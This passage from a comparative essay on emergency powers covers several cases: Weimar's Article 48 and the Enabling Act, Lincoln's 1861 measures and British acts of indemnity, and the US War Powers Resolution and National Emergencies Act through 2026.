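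The four-year sunset clause had a similar weakness. Parliaments in working democracies also tend to renew temporary powers, but they can refuse. A sunset clause depends on someone having that freedom, and this act gave the government four years to eliminate it. Hitler had told the Reichstag that he would use the act only for essential measures, but his government made 218 laws under it before the end of 1933. The Reichstag passed only seven more in the whole Nazi period, and two of these renewed the act.

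### Schmitt's two kinds of dictator

Carl Schmitt's *Die Diktatur* (1921) distinguishes two kinds of dictator, a distinction that separates Sulla from the early Roman dictators and also helps to classify these events. A "commissarial" dictator acts on a commission from an existing authority. He may suspend parts of the constitution, but only to remove a danger to it, and his power ends when the danger does. A "sovereign" dictator sees the existing order as the problem and sets out to replace it. He claims to act for the people, whose power to make a constitution stands above any constitution in force. Schmitt's main example was the National Convention of the French Revolution, which suspended its own new constitution in 1793 and governed without one.

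Schmitt placed the president's powers under Article 48 in the first category, but he read them broadly. *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (2010) describes how he and his colleague Erwin Jacobi defended this reading at the first conference of German constitutional lawyers, in Jena in 1924. They argued that the president could depart from the constitution's legal guarantees if necessary to save its "political substance". On the narrower reading, the president could suspend the seven listed rights but had to respect the rest of the constitution.

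In Schmitt's terms, Ebert was a commissarial dictator, and Hitler was a sovereign dictator after the Enabling Act. The years between are harder to classify. Brüning said he was protecting the state's finances, and Papen said he was restoring order in Prussia, although Papen and his circle also wanted a more authoritarian constitution. The distinction depends on what a dictator intends, and a dictator who means to replace the constitution has good reason to say he is saving it. The Enabling Act even took the phrase "distress of people and Reich" in its title from an act of December 1923.

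Schmitt saw one of the dangers in 1928, when he argued that a two-thirds majority could change individual articles but could not use the amendment procedure to destroy the constitution as a whole. Schneider reports that the leading commentators of the day, Gerhard Anschütz and Richard Thoma, rejected this. They held that the constitution placed no limit on amendments, and this was the prevailing view in 1933. Schmitt did not stand by the implications of his argument. He represented Papen's side in the Prussian case, joined the Nazi party in 1933 and welcomed the Enabling Act as the provisional constitution of a new Germany.

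### How much blame does Article 48 deserve?

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* calls the provision fundamental to Hitler's rise to power, with good reason. The provision let three successive chancellors govern without a majority. Morsey adds that years of decrees and enabling acts had accustomed Germans to a parliament that was pushed aside or stepped aside voluntarily. The Fire Decree, which made the March 1933 election so unequal, was also based directly on Article 48.

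Defenders of the article point to 1923. French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, money was losing its value by the hour, Communists had entered the governments of Saxony and Thuringia while planning a revolution, and in November Hitler tried to seize power in Munich. Ebert used Article 48 to send troops into the two states and to give executive power first to the defence minister and then to General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army. Seeckt had little sympathy for the republic, but he gave the powers back early in 1924. The republic survived, and it might well have fallen if Ebert had needed a new law for every step.

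Article 48 deserves some of the credit for ending the crisis of 1923, but the new currency that stopped the inflation came from a decree under the October 1923 enabling act, which the Reichstag had voted for. Hindenburg used the same article ten years later, so 1923 mainly shows that it was safe with a president who wanted parliament to recover, and the drafters could not count on always having one.

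Another defence of Article 48 is that the real problem was the lack of a parliamentary majority, and the article only filled the gap. This is largely right for the period after September 1930. By July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats. They could bring down any government but would never have formed one together. Without Article 48, Germany would still have had no majority, and possibly no budget.

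The argument is weaker for the summer of 1930. The Social Democrats had been in government until March, and a deal with them may have been possible. Brüning made little effort to reach one, probably in part because he already had the signed order in his briefcase. If he had needed their votes, he might have had to compromise, and the September election in which the Nazis made gains might not have happened. This is uncertain, because the coalition had already broken down once over much the same question.

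Endo, in *Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution*, observes that critics have mostly judged the article by its consequences. This is a useful warning, because knowing about 1933 makes every earlier decree look like a step towards it. But the constitution's text had a visible fault from the start, because the president could dissolve the Reichstag, the only body that could revoke his measures. If he had lacked that power, Article 48 would still have been broad and vague, but Brüning's decree would have ended on 18 July 1930, when the Reichstag voted to revoke it.

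### West Germany's emergency rules of 1968

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, responded to this history by making the president largely ceremonial and by protecting some principles, including democracy and the federal system, from any amendment. The president can dissolve the parliament, now called the Bundestag, only if it fails to elect a chancellor by an absolute majority, or if a chancellor loses a vote of confidence and asks for an election. Schneider notes that the limit on amendments is close to what Schmitt had proposed in 1928.

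The Basic Law at first had no rules for governing the country in a war. In 1968 a coalition of the two largest parties added them, despite mass protests from people who feared another Article 48. The main addition was the "state of defence", which applies when an armed attack on the country has begun or is imminent.

Under Germany's Basic Law, the government can request a state of defence but cannot declare one. A declaration requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, including a majority of all its members, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a Joint Committee of members of both chambers decides instead, also by two-thirds. No member of the committee may belong to the government. If an attack has started and none of these bodies can act at once, the state of defence is considered declared.

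The Basic Law has no list of rights that an emergency suspends. During an emergency, a law may change how the state compensates people for property it takes, and may let the police hold someone for up to four days if no judge is available sooner. The Joint Committee can pass laws when the Bundestag cannot meet, but it cannot amend the Basic Law or set aside any part of it.

Nobody can dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence. If its term or that of a state parliament would run out during the emergency, the term continues until six months after the emergency ends. The Constitutional Court must be able to go on working, and the Joint Committee can change the law governing it only if the court agrees the change is necessary to keep it functioning. The Bundestag can end the state of defence at any time by an ordinary majority with the Bundesrat's consent, so an emergency is easier to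 end than to begin.

The government has more freedom in responding to unrest at home. It can send soldiers against armed insurgents on its own authority when the police cannot cope, but it must withdraw them if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it.

Germany has never declared a state of defence, so the Basic Law's main emergency rules are untested. They also would not apply to a crisis like that of July 1930, which began with a budget deficit. For that kind of deadlock, the Basic Law relies mainly on a rule from 1949 that lets the Bundestag remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so parties united only by their opposition to the government can no longer vote it out.

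## Acting first and seeking approval later: Lincoln in 1861 and the acts of indemnity

West Germany's rules of 1968 set out in advance who may do what in a war. Abraham Lincoln had few such rules to rely on when the American Civil War began in April 1861. The US Constitution gave Congress the power to raise armies and authorise spending, but Congress was not sitting. Lincoln took the measures he thought necessary and asked Congress to approve them afterwards, which lawyers call retrospective ratification.

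### Eighty days without Congress

Seven southern states had declared they were leaving the Union by the time Lincoln took office on 4 March. On 12 April southern forces opened fire on Fort Sumter, a federal post in Charleston harbour. Three days later Lincoln called out 75,000 militia and summoned Congress to meet on 4 July, a date he chose himself, which gave him 80 days to act alone.

Lincoln took most of the disputed measures in the first three weeks. He proclaimed a blockade of the ports of seven southern states on 19 April and added Virginia and North Carolina on 27 April. On 3 May he called for 42,034 volunteers and enlarged the regular army by 22,714 men and the navy by 18,000, according to a Senate resolution in The American Annual Cyclopaedia's *Congress of the United States, 1861*.

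Lincoln also spent money that Congress had not appropriated. In his *Special Message* of May 1862, he told Congress that he had ordered the Treasury to advance $2 million, without security, to three private citizens in New York for urgent military needs. He did not rely on the government's own departments because he believed many of their officials were disloyal.

The measure that caused the most anger was the suspension of habeas corpus, the court order that makes a jailer bring a prisoner before a judge and justify holding him. After a mob in Baltimore attacked troops on their way to Washington, Lincoln authorised General Winfield Scott on 27 April to suspend the writ along the route from Philadelphia to the capital, which let the army hold civilians without charge. Lincoln also authorised suspension in part of Florida on 10 May, and between Philadelphia and New York on 2 July. Duelholm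 points out in *Lincoln's Suspension of the Writ of Habeas Corpus* that Congress was due to meet two days after the July order and would almost certainly have given permission, but Lincoln apparently did not think he needed it.

In his message of 1862, Lincoln said there had been no time to convene Congress. This is convincing for late April, when rebels had cut the railways and telegraph lines into Washington. It is less convincing for June, when the route to the capital was open again, although some states had not yet elected their House members.

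### What Congress approved

When Congress met, Lincoln said in his *July 4th Message to Congress* that he believed the militia call and the blockade were strictly legal. He was less sure about the volunteers and the larger army and navy. He had ordered these "whether strictly legal or not", because the public demanded them and the danger required them, and he trusted Congress to ratify them. He added that he had done nothing Congress could not have authorised.

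Lincoln gave two arguments for suspending habeas corpus. First, he asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted, and the government fall apart, to avoid breaking that one. Second, he denied that he had broken it. He argued that the Constitution allows suspension in a rebellion without naming who may order it, and that its framers could hardly have wanted a danger to run its course until Congress could meet. He left Congress to decide whether to legislate on the subject.

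Lincoln's supporters in the Senate proposed a joint resolution that listed six of his measures, including two of the habeas corpus orders, and declared them all legal. Several senators who supported the war disliked the resolution. John Sherman of Ohio said he would have done exactly what Lincoln did, but could not declare under oath that suspending habeas corpus and enlarging the regular army were legal. Lyman Trumbull of Illinois doubted that Congress could make an unconstitutional act legal by saying so, and preferred to grant powers for the future. John Breckinridge of Kentucky, who opposed the war, argued that if a bare majority could validate a breach of the Constitution, it could rewrite the Constitution without following the amendment procedure.

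The Senate never passed the resolution. Instead, on 6 August, the last day of the session, Congress attached a ratification clause to an act that set privates' pay at $13 a month. The clause, printed in the War Department's *General Orders, No. 54*, covers the president's acts, proclamations and orders since 4 March "respecting the army and navy", the militia and the volunteers. It makes them as valid as if Congress had authorised them beforehand. The American Annual Cyclopaedia treats this as achieving the resolution's purpose, but the clause does not mention habeas corpus.

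The vote was a weak test of whether Congress approved of Lincoln's actions. A member who voted against the clause would also have voted against paying the soldiers, and rejecting it would have put the army's legal basis in doubt two weeks after its defeat at Bull Run. Congress also did not have all the facts. Lincoln's July message had not mentioned the $2 million, and he explained the payment only after the House censured his former war secretary, Simon Cameron, over related dealings. Lincoln replied that he and the rest of the cabinet were at least equally responsible. He said he knew of no money lost, but admitted some of these measures had been "without any authority of law".

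### Habeas corpus after August 1861

By then a court had ruled against the suspension. On 25 May soldiers took John Merryman, a Maryland planter, from his bed at two in the morning on suspicion of helping to lead an armed secessionist company. *Ex parte Merryman and Debates on Civil Liberties During the Civil War* (Ragsdale, 2007) recounts how Merryman's lawyers applied to Roger Taney, the chief justice of the Supreme Court, who also sat as a judge in Maryland. Taney ordered General George Cadwalader to produce the prisoner. Cadwalader refused, citing the president's authority, and when Taney began contempt proceedings, a guard at the fort would not let the marshal in.

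Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the writ, because the suspension clause is in Article I of the Constitution, which covers the legislature. Early legal commentary generally supported his reading, but he had written the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which denied citizenship to Black Americans, and many northerners thought he was helping the rebels. Taney knew he could not enforce an order to release Merryman, so he did not issue one. He sent the papers to Lincoln, who left no record of a response.

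Congress withheld its approval of Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus in August 1861, but the arrests continued. In September 1862 he extended the suspension to the whole country for people who resisted the draft or engaged in any "disloyal practice".

Congress finally passed the Habeas Corpus Act on 3 March 1863. *Congressional Debate over the Habeas Corpus Act of 1863*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, explains that the Act began as a bill to protect officials from lawsuits by people they had arrested. Trumbull turned it into a compromise. It said that the president "is authorized" to suspend the writ, which suited both those who thought he already had the power and those who thought Congress was giving it to him. In return, his secretaries of state and war had to send the courts lists of their civilian prisoners, and judges had to free any prisoner whom the next grand jury did not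 indict, provided the prisoner swore loyalty. The Act kept the protection for officials by making a presidential order a defence in any civil or criminal case over an arrest or search.

The secretaries had to supply the lists only "as soon as may be practicable", and Duelholm finds that apparently none reached the courts in the months that followed. He concludes that Lincoln evaded the law. Many prisoners therefore did not receive the hearings meant to balance the immunity that officials received from Congress.

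### The Prize Cases

A week later the Supreme Court decided whether the navy could keep ships it had seized under the blockade before 13 July 1861, when Congress first gave Lincoln authority to declare a state of insurrection. Wiecek reports in *Prize Cases 2 Black (67 U.S.) 635 (1863)* that the justices upheld the blockade five to four.

Justice Robert Grier, writing for the majority, held that a civil war existed in fact once the rebels had attacked, and that the president had to meet it without waiting for Congress to call it a war. By this reasoning Lincoln had needed no ratification, but Grier added that if he had, Congress had supplied it and cured any defect. Justice Samuel Nelson and three colleagues, including Taney, dissented, arguing that only Congress could turn a rebellion into a war in the legal sense. Wiecek quotes their description of the fighting before 13 July as Lincoln's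 "personal war". Casebriefs, a collection of case summaries for law students, adds that the dissenters called the ratification an ex post facto law, one that penalises people for something that was lawful when they did it.

The majority relied on ratification only as a fallback argument, so the case does not establish what would have happened if Congress had refused. The majority's main argument went further than anything Congress had voted for. Teaching American History's *The Prize Cases* notes that lawyers have often cited the decision as a precedent for broad presidential power in wartime.

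### Acts of indemnity

Britain had a much older practice of approving illegal acts afterwards. An act of indemnity is a statute that frees people from liability for having broken the law. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), called it the legalisation of illegality.

Officials needed these acts because an unlawful arrest remained unlawful even while habeas corpus was suspended. When Parliament suspended it, as it did for much of the 1790s during the war with revolutionary France, a prisoner could no longer make a court examine his detention, but he could sue once the suspension ended. In 1801 Parliament therefore passed an act protecting officials for arrests going back to 1793, and it did something similar after the suspension of 1817.

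Dicey thought this arrangement restrained officials. A minister who broke the law had to hope for an indemnity that Parliament might refuse, and even if Parliament agreed, the act might not protect him if he had acted from spite or cruelty. An Irish case supports Dicey. During the rebellion of 1798, Thomas Judkin-Fitzgerald, the high sheriff of Tipperary, had a teacher of French named Wright flogged over a note in French that Fitzgerald could not read. Wright sued, and although the Irish Parliament had passed an indemnity act, the judges would not extend it to a magistrate who had acted without honest inquiry. The jury awarded Wright £500. The verdict did not stop Fitzgerald from becoming a baronet in 1801.

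The restraint was weaker in the colonies. In 1865 Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, put down a rising at Morant Bay, and his forces killed more than 400 people. The island's legislature passed an indemnity act, and Eyre himself, as governor, gave it the assent it needed. When a Jamaican named Phillips sued him in England, the judges held in 1870 that the act protected Eyre.

South Africa used indemnity to shield repression. After police shot dead 69 people at Sharpeville in March 1960, Parliament passed an act in 1961 that barred claims over official acts done in good faith to suppress disorder. It passed another after the Soweto uprising of June 1976, in which police killed hundreds of people, many of them schoolchildren. The 1977 act applied from the first day of the uprising and presumed good faith, so an injured person or bereaved family had to prove that the officer had lacked it.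 Only white South Africans could vote for that parliament, and nearly all the victims were Black. By 1985 the government was including an indemnity in its emergency regulations, so officers were protected before they acted, instead of being forgiven afterwards for particular acts.

### Locke's prerogative and Gross's model

John Locke gave the classic defence of acting outside the law in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He defined "prerogative" as the power to act at discretion for the public good without the law's permission, and sometimes against the law. He argued that it was needed because legislatures do not sit all the time and are too large to act quickly, and because no law can foresee every case. His example is a man who pulls down an innocent neighbour's house to stop a fire from spreading.

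Locke thought the people would not complain while a ruler used prerogative for their good. If the ruler abused it, no judge on earth could settle the dispute, and the people could only "appeal to heaven", by which Locke meant resistance. Locke also warned that good princes had been the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors claimed the same powers. Machiavelli had used the same worry about precedent to argue for a lawful emergency office.

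The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed a modern version in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), which he calls the "extra-legal measures" model. It relies on ordinary accountability instead of revolt, and the argument has five steps:

1. In a grave crisis, officials will sometimes do things that the law forbids, whatever the constitution provides.
2. Stretching the law to permit these acts does lasting damage, because the wider reading remains available after the crisis. The law should therefore continue to forbid them.
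3. An official who thinks such an act is necessary may commit it, but he must disclose it and must not pretend that it was legal.
4. The public then judges him, directly or through juries, prosecutors, elections and the legislature. It may ratify what he did, for example by an act of indemnity. If it does not, he may face prosecution, lawsuits or the loss of his office.
5. He cannot know the verdict when he acts, and that risk should deter him unless the need is serious.

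Lincoln came closest to this model when he told Congress that his enlargement of the army might not have been legal. He departed from it on habeas corpus, where he insisted that he had broken no law. That claim gave later presidents the kind of wider reading of their powers that Gross wants to avoid.

The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), objects that the model would not keep illegality exceptional. Once officials know that the public tends to forgive, the threat of punishment will lose its force. A frightened public may approve almost anything, especially if someone else suffers. Dyzenhaus wants parliaments, courts and specialised tribunals to design emergency powers together, so that officials always act under law and somebody can review what they do.

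Gross replies that approval is never certain, an argument he developed with Fionnuala Ní Aoláin in *Law in Times of Crisis* (2006). The public decides later, when it may be calmer and know more, and an official who guesses wrong faces the consequences personally. Gross also thinks that lawful emergency powers carry a similar danger. Judges tend to defer to the government in a crisis, and their rulings then become part of the law.

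The history gives both men some support. Cicero went into exile for executions that the Senate had encouraged, so the personal risk can be real. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), all five justices from the *Prize Cases* majority ruled that the president could not try civilians before military tribunals where the ordinary courts were open, but by then the Union had won the war and Lincoln was dead. The South African indemnities fit Dyzenhaus's objection closely, since the people the police were shooting could not vote and those who could kept re-electing the same party.

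### When later approval restrains anyone

Later approval works as a check only if the approving body is still free to refuse. Congress was formally free in August 1861, but it could not have lifted the blockade or sent the army home without risking defeat in the war. It could have refused to approve the arrests with much less risk, since the army could have released some prisoners or handed them to the courts. The longer an official acts alone, the more the approving body has to treat his measures as settled, so his power to choose when it meets matters as much as the vote.

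The body that gives approval afterward must also know what it is approving. Lincoln disclosed most of his measures promptly, so senators could vote on them one by one. They could not vote on the $2 million, which he had not disclosed. A general indemnity makes this problem worse, because it forgives acts that nobody has yet uncovered.

A legislature's refusal to approve an emergency action must also have consequences. The legislature cannot give a prisoner back his months in jail, but it can free him, let him claim damages or remove the official responsible. Congress did none of these things when it left the suspension of habeas corpus out of the Act of 6 August. Lincoln did not treat the omission as an obstacle, and the 1863 Act later took away most of the prisoners' chance of damages.

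### Silence and the 60-day limit

Congress tried to make its own failure to act count as a refusal when it passed the War Powers Resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. On paper, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours, and must then withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress authorises the fighting or extends the period. He can take up to 30 more days if he needs them to withdraw the forces safely.

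Presidents have avoided this result in several ways. They usually describe their reports as "consistent with" the resolution, to avoid conceding that the 60 days have begun. In 1999 Bill Clinton's air campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days, and his lawyers argued that Congress had authorised it by funding it. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration argued that bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities", because American forces faced little risk. The House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, but it continued. Courts have generally declined to hear such disputes.

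Congress may also order a withdrawal at any time by a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in an immigration case, and presidents of both parties have treated this one as invalid. An order that binds the president therefore needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Donald Trump vetoed resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, and the Senate failed to override either veto.

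The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has tested the limit again. Congress first backed resolutions against the war in June, more than a month after the 60 days had passed (Zengerle, 2026, *Explainer-Congress has backed Iran war powers resolutions. Now what?*). On 23 June the Senate adopted one that told Trump to end the war or seek authorisation, but *Congress Invokes War Powers Resolution on Iran War* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) quotes a report that it had no legal force. A day later, after a tense meeting with Trump, several Republicans changed sides and a separate measure failed.

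In July the administration notified Congress that military action had restarted. CBS News' *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers* (2026) reported that the House again voted to direct an end to the war. The Senate rejected that resolution by 50 votes to 49 on 24 September. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reports that Republican Senator Thom Tillis supported it for the first time because 60 days had passed since the July notice. The war was then almost seven months old, so by his count a pause in the fighting had restarted the 60-day period. In November the Senate rejected another House-passed resolution by 51 votes to 48, according to Republic World's *US Senate Republicans Block Iran War Powers Resolution*.

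Under the 1973 law as written, the war could continue only if Trump's supporters found a majority for it. In practice, his opponents had to find a majority to stop it, and the war continued even after they found one in June. The written default rule has failed because the president decides how to count the 60 days and nobody makes him comply when they run out.

Congress has had more success when it has cut off funding. In the summer of 1973, a few months before it passed the War Powers Resolution, it banned spending on the bombing of Cambodia after 15 August, and Nixon ended the bombing on that date.

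## The United States National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 out of the same distrust of presidents that had led to the War Powers Resolution three years earlier. A Senate committee had found four national emergencies still in effect, according to the journalist Becky Little at History.com. Franklin Roosevelt had declared the oldest in 1933, during a run on the banks. Harry Truman had declared one over the Korean War, and Richard Nixon had declared two, over a postal strike and the balance of payments.

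Presidents still used the old declarations for purposes that had little to do with the original crisis. In 1968, for example, Lyndon Johnson relied on Truman's to restrict American companies' investments abroad. Hundreds of statutes gave presidents extra powers in an emergency, but no general law defined when an emergency was over. The new Act ended the four old emergencies and set a procedure for future ones.

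### How an emergency starts and continues

The procedure has four parts:

1. The president declares an emergency in a proclamation or executive order and publishes it. He needs nobody's consent, and the Act does not define an emergency.
2. He names the statutes whose powers he means to use, because the Act itself grants none. They vary widely, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* mentions one that waives rules on disposing of garbage at sea. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 provisions that require nothing more than a declaration.
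3. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice, in the 90 days before the anniversary, that it will continue.
4. Every six months, each chamber of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it, in the wording of the statute on govinfo, the government's publishing site.

The president both declares an emergency and holds the resulting powers, as the German president did under Article 48. Under the Act's sunset clause, an emergency ends after one year unless the president renews it, but he can do so with one signature and does not have to prove that the danger continues. In September 2026 Trump extended the emergency that George W. Bush had declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He explained that "the terrorist threat continues", according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

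Even a president who has little wish to keep an emergency in place has reasons to renew it, because many sanctions depend on an emergency declaration and would end with it. Julie Myers Wood, who worked on the post-2001 terrorism sanctions at the Treasury, has written that nobody decided to make them permanent. Truthout quotes her explanation that the renewals continued because letting the sanctions lapse was "unthinkable" and reopening them was "problematic".

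Congress has mostly neglected its role under the Act. The text suggests a vote on every emergency every six months, but both chambers treat the vote as optional and hold one only if a member introduces a resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. LegBranch's *The National Emergencies Act of 1976* explains that after a committee reports a resolution, the chamber must vote within three days unless it gives itself longer. A determined minority should therefore be able to force a vote, but neither chamber voted on ending an emergency until 2019.

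Emergencies declared under the Act have accumulated. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, updated to 24 June 2026, lists 91 declarations, of which 47 were less than a year old or had a current renewal notice. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) put the number at 38 five years earlier. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency, and the latest notice on the list is from November 2025.

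It is hard to say what some of the declarations on the list are responding to. In 2014 Barack Obama cancelled the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency concerning Iraq but left the declaration in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. Four other declarations, including one over swine flu in 2009, appear never to have been renewed or formally ended, so under the Act they should have lapsed after a year.

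### How Chadha turned a majority into two-thirds

The 1976 Act originally let a simple majority in each chamber end an emergency by concurrent resolution.

The Supreme Court made that impossible in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which also weakened the War Powers Resolution. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the attorney general had decided to let him remain. The House of Representatives reversed the decision under a law that allowed either chamber to do so. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress had put similar "legislative vetoes" into nearly 200 statutes, and the Court's reasoning applied to all of them.

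In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. *Reality Check*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, says Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber just to keep its own legislative authority.

If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 of the 100 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of either 34 senators or 146 representatives. Under the original rule, 51 senators and 218 representatives could have ended it. *Chadha* removed that check but left intact the president's power to declare emergencies, which Congress might never have granted without the check.

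The Brennan Center's list shows only one emergency that Congress has ended. In April 2023 Joe Biden signed a resolution terminating the Covid-19 emergency of 2020. His administration had opposed the resolution but already planned to end the emergency a month later.

### The border wall

The Act had its first serious test on 15 February 2019. Trump had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. After a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave him $1.375 billion for fencing. He signed the spending bill, declared an emergency the same day and used it to take $3.6 billion from the military construction budget. Lawfare's *Congress Should Limit the Emergency Powers of All Presidents* described this as spending billions on a wall that Congress had refused to fund. Trump told reporters that he "didn't need to do this" but wanted to build the wall faster.

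Both chambers voted to end the emergency twice that year, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

| Vote in 2019 | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| First resolution, February and March | 245–182 | 59–41 |
| Attempt to override the veto, March | 248–181 (286 needed) | No vote |
| Second resolution, September | 236–174 | 54–41 |
| Attempt to override the veto, October | No vote | 53–36 (60 needed) |

Twelve Republican senators opposed their own president in the first Senate vote, a large number by recent standards, but the emergency remained in effect.

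Opponents also sued. Judges mostly avoided asking whether an emergency existed and instead considered whether the law on military construction covered a border wall. A federal appeals court ruled in October 2020 that it did not, but building had continued during the appeals. Trump renewed the emergency on 15 January 2021, five days before leaving office. After winning the election, Biden ended it on his first day as president, before the Supreme Court had decided whether the law covered the wall. Trump declared the emergency again on the day he returned to office in January 2025, after winning again.

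### The tariffs of 2025

Most declarations invoke a second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once the president has declared an emergency under the 1976 Act, IEEPA lets him block property, payments and trade to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. For almost half a century, presidents used IEEPA for sanctions but never to impose a tariff.

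The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) describes how President Trump used emergency declarations to impose tariffs. In February 2025, citing drug smuggling, he imposed duties of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. In April he declared another emergency over the trade deficit, which the United States had run for about 50 years, and imposed duties of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often. Within a week he raised the new duty on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% and then to 125%, which brought the total on most of them to 145%.

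The Senate voted several times to end these emergencies, including three times in one week of October 2025, but never with more than 52 votes. In the House, Republican leaders prevented a vote for most of the year. The Act sets the deadlines for a resolution in calendar days, so in March the majority adopted a rule that no day for the rest of the session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against the February emergencies. It later protected the April emergency in the same way. In February 2026, after the block had expired, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency over Canada, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

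Importers and a dozen states had more success in court. The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, and an appeals court agreed in August. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the lower courts suspended their orders while the government appealed, and the government kept collecting the tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority read this as not including the power to tax them. By then the first tariffs had been in force for just over a year, including almost nine months after the first judgment against them.

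Chief Justice John Roberts also discussed the emergency system in a part of his opinion that only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. He wrote that, on the government's reading, a president could impose unlimited tariffs by declaring an emergency, no court could review the declaration, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop him. The three justices would not read so large a power into vague wording. The other three members of the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The lawyer John Vecchione pointed out on the podcast Unwritten Law that IEEPA had also once contained a legislative veto, and said its loss had created a "one-way ratchet" that disturbed Gorsuch.

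By the time of the ruling, the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Court did not say how the government should return the money. A refund goes to the importer who paid the duty, so it does little for customers who paid higher prices. The Cato Institute, whose scholars fought the tariffs in court, estimates that they cost the average household $1,000 in 2025.

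Trump imposed replacement tariffs within hours under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section does not require a declared emergency, but it limits tariffs to 15% and 150 days unless Congress agrees to more. The ruling therefore did not end his tariffs, but it forced him to use a power with limits he could not extend alone.

The emergency over the trade deficit also remained in force. Trump renewed it on 24 March 2026, a month after losing the case. The Court had decided only what IEEPA allows a president to do in an emergency, and had not considered whether a deficit that had lasted half a century counted as an emergency.

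### What a court can review

Diamond explains that courts often regard the existence of an emergency as a "political question" that they should leave to the elected branches. They can still decide whether a statute permits a particular measure, and they struck down the tariffs on that ground. They have much less basis for review when the statute requires only that the president has declared an emergency.

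The national energy emergency, which Trump declared on his first day back in office, shows the problem. He used it to waive limits on his power to direct investment under the Defense Production Act, a waiver that requires only a declared emergency. The administration justified the emergency by saying that the country produced too little energy, but it was also trying to stop new wind farms. Diamond argues that judges should look harder for pretexts by ordering the government to disclose more evidence and by holding factual hearings. This would probably catch some weak declarations, but it would also let judges second-guess a president during a real crisis, and full hearings take time.

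The practical effects begin before a court rules. The Energy Department has ordered several coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates. Grist's *Trump vowed to stop an 'energy emergency.'* reports that one of them, in Michigan, has cost electricity customers in the Midwest almost $300 million.

### The defence: most emergencies are sanctions

The wall and the tariffs are unusual. The Brennan Center lists all but seven of the 91 declarations as involving IEEPA. Most of these freeze the property of particular foreign officials, terrorists or traffickers, or restrict dealings with one country. An emergency over Burundi, for example, lasted from 2015 to 2021, and hardly any Americans would have noticed it. On this view, the figure of 47 mostly measures how many sanctions programmes the United States runs. Diamond, a strong critic of Trump's declarations, agrees that earlier presidents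 generally saved their other emergency powers for genuine crises.

Congress also seems to want these programmes. It has passed laws that tell presidents to impose sanctions with IEEPA powers, including one in 2017 aimed at Russia, Iran and North Korea. In 2019, Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden proposed ending emergencies after 72 hours unless Congress approved them, but they exempted IEEPA, according to Reason's *Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden Pitch New Limitations on Presidential Emergency*. Few members would want to vote to release a dictator's bank accounts, and they can avoid the vote by doing nothing.

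This explains why Congress tolerated the system for so long, but it does not make the system safe. The tariffs came from the same statute and the same kind of declaration as the sanctions, and the 1976 Act makes it no easier for Congress to stop a tax on all imports than a freeze on one general's assets.

Emergency declarations have also become more frequent. Between 1981 and the start of 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists 11 from the first 17 months of Trump's second term. Diamond finds that in a single year Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as any predecessor did in a whole presidency. This count is rough because it includes any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency", but the difference is large.

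### Proposals to reverse the default

After the wall declaration, members of both parties proposed making emergencies end unless Congress approved them. Cato Institute's *Emergency Exit Strategy* describes three bills from 2019: the Paul–Wyden bill, one from Representative Tom Reed with a 60-day limit, and one from Senator Mike Lee with a 30-day limit. Lee's bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would also have required a vote of Congress for each annual renewal. Twelve of the 14 members of a Senate committee supported it, according to the Brennan Center, but it did not become law.

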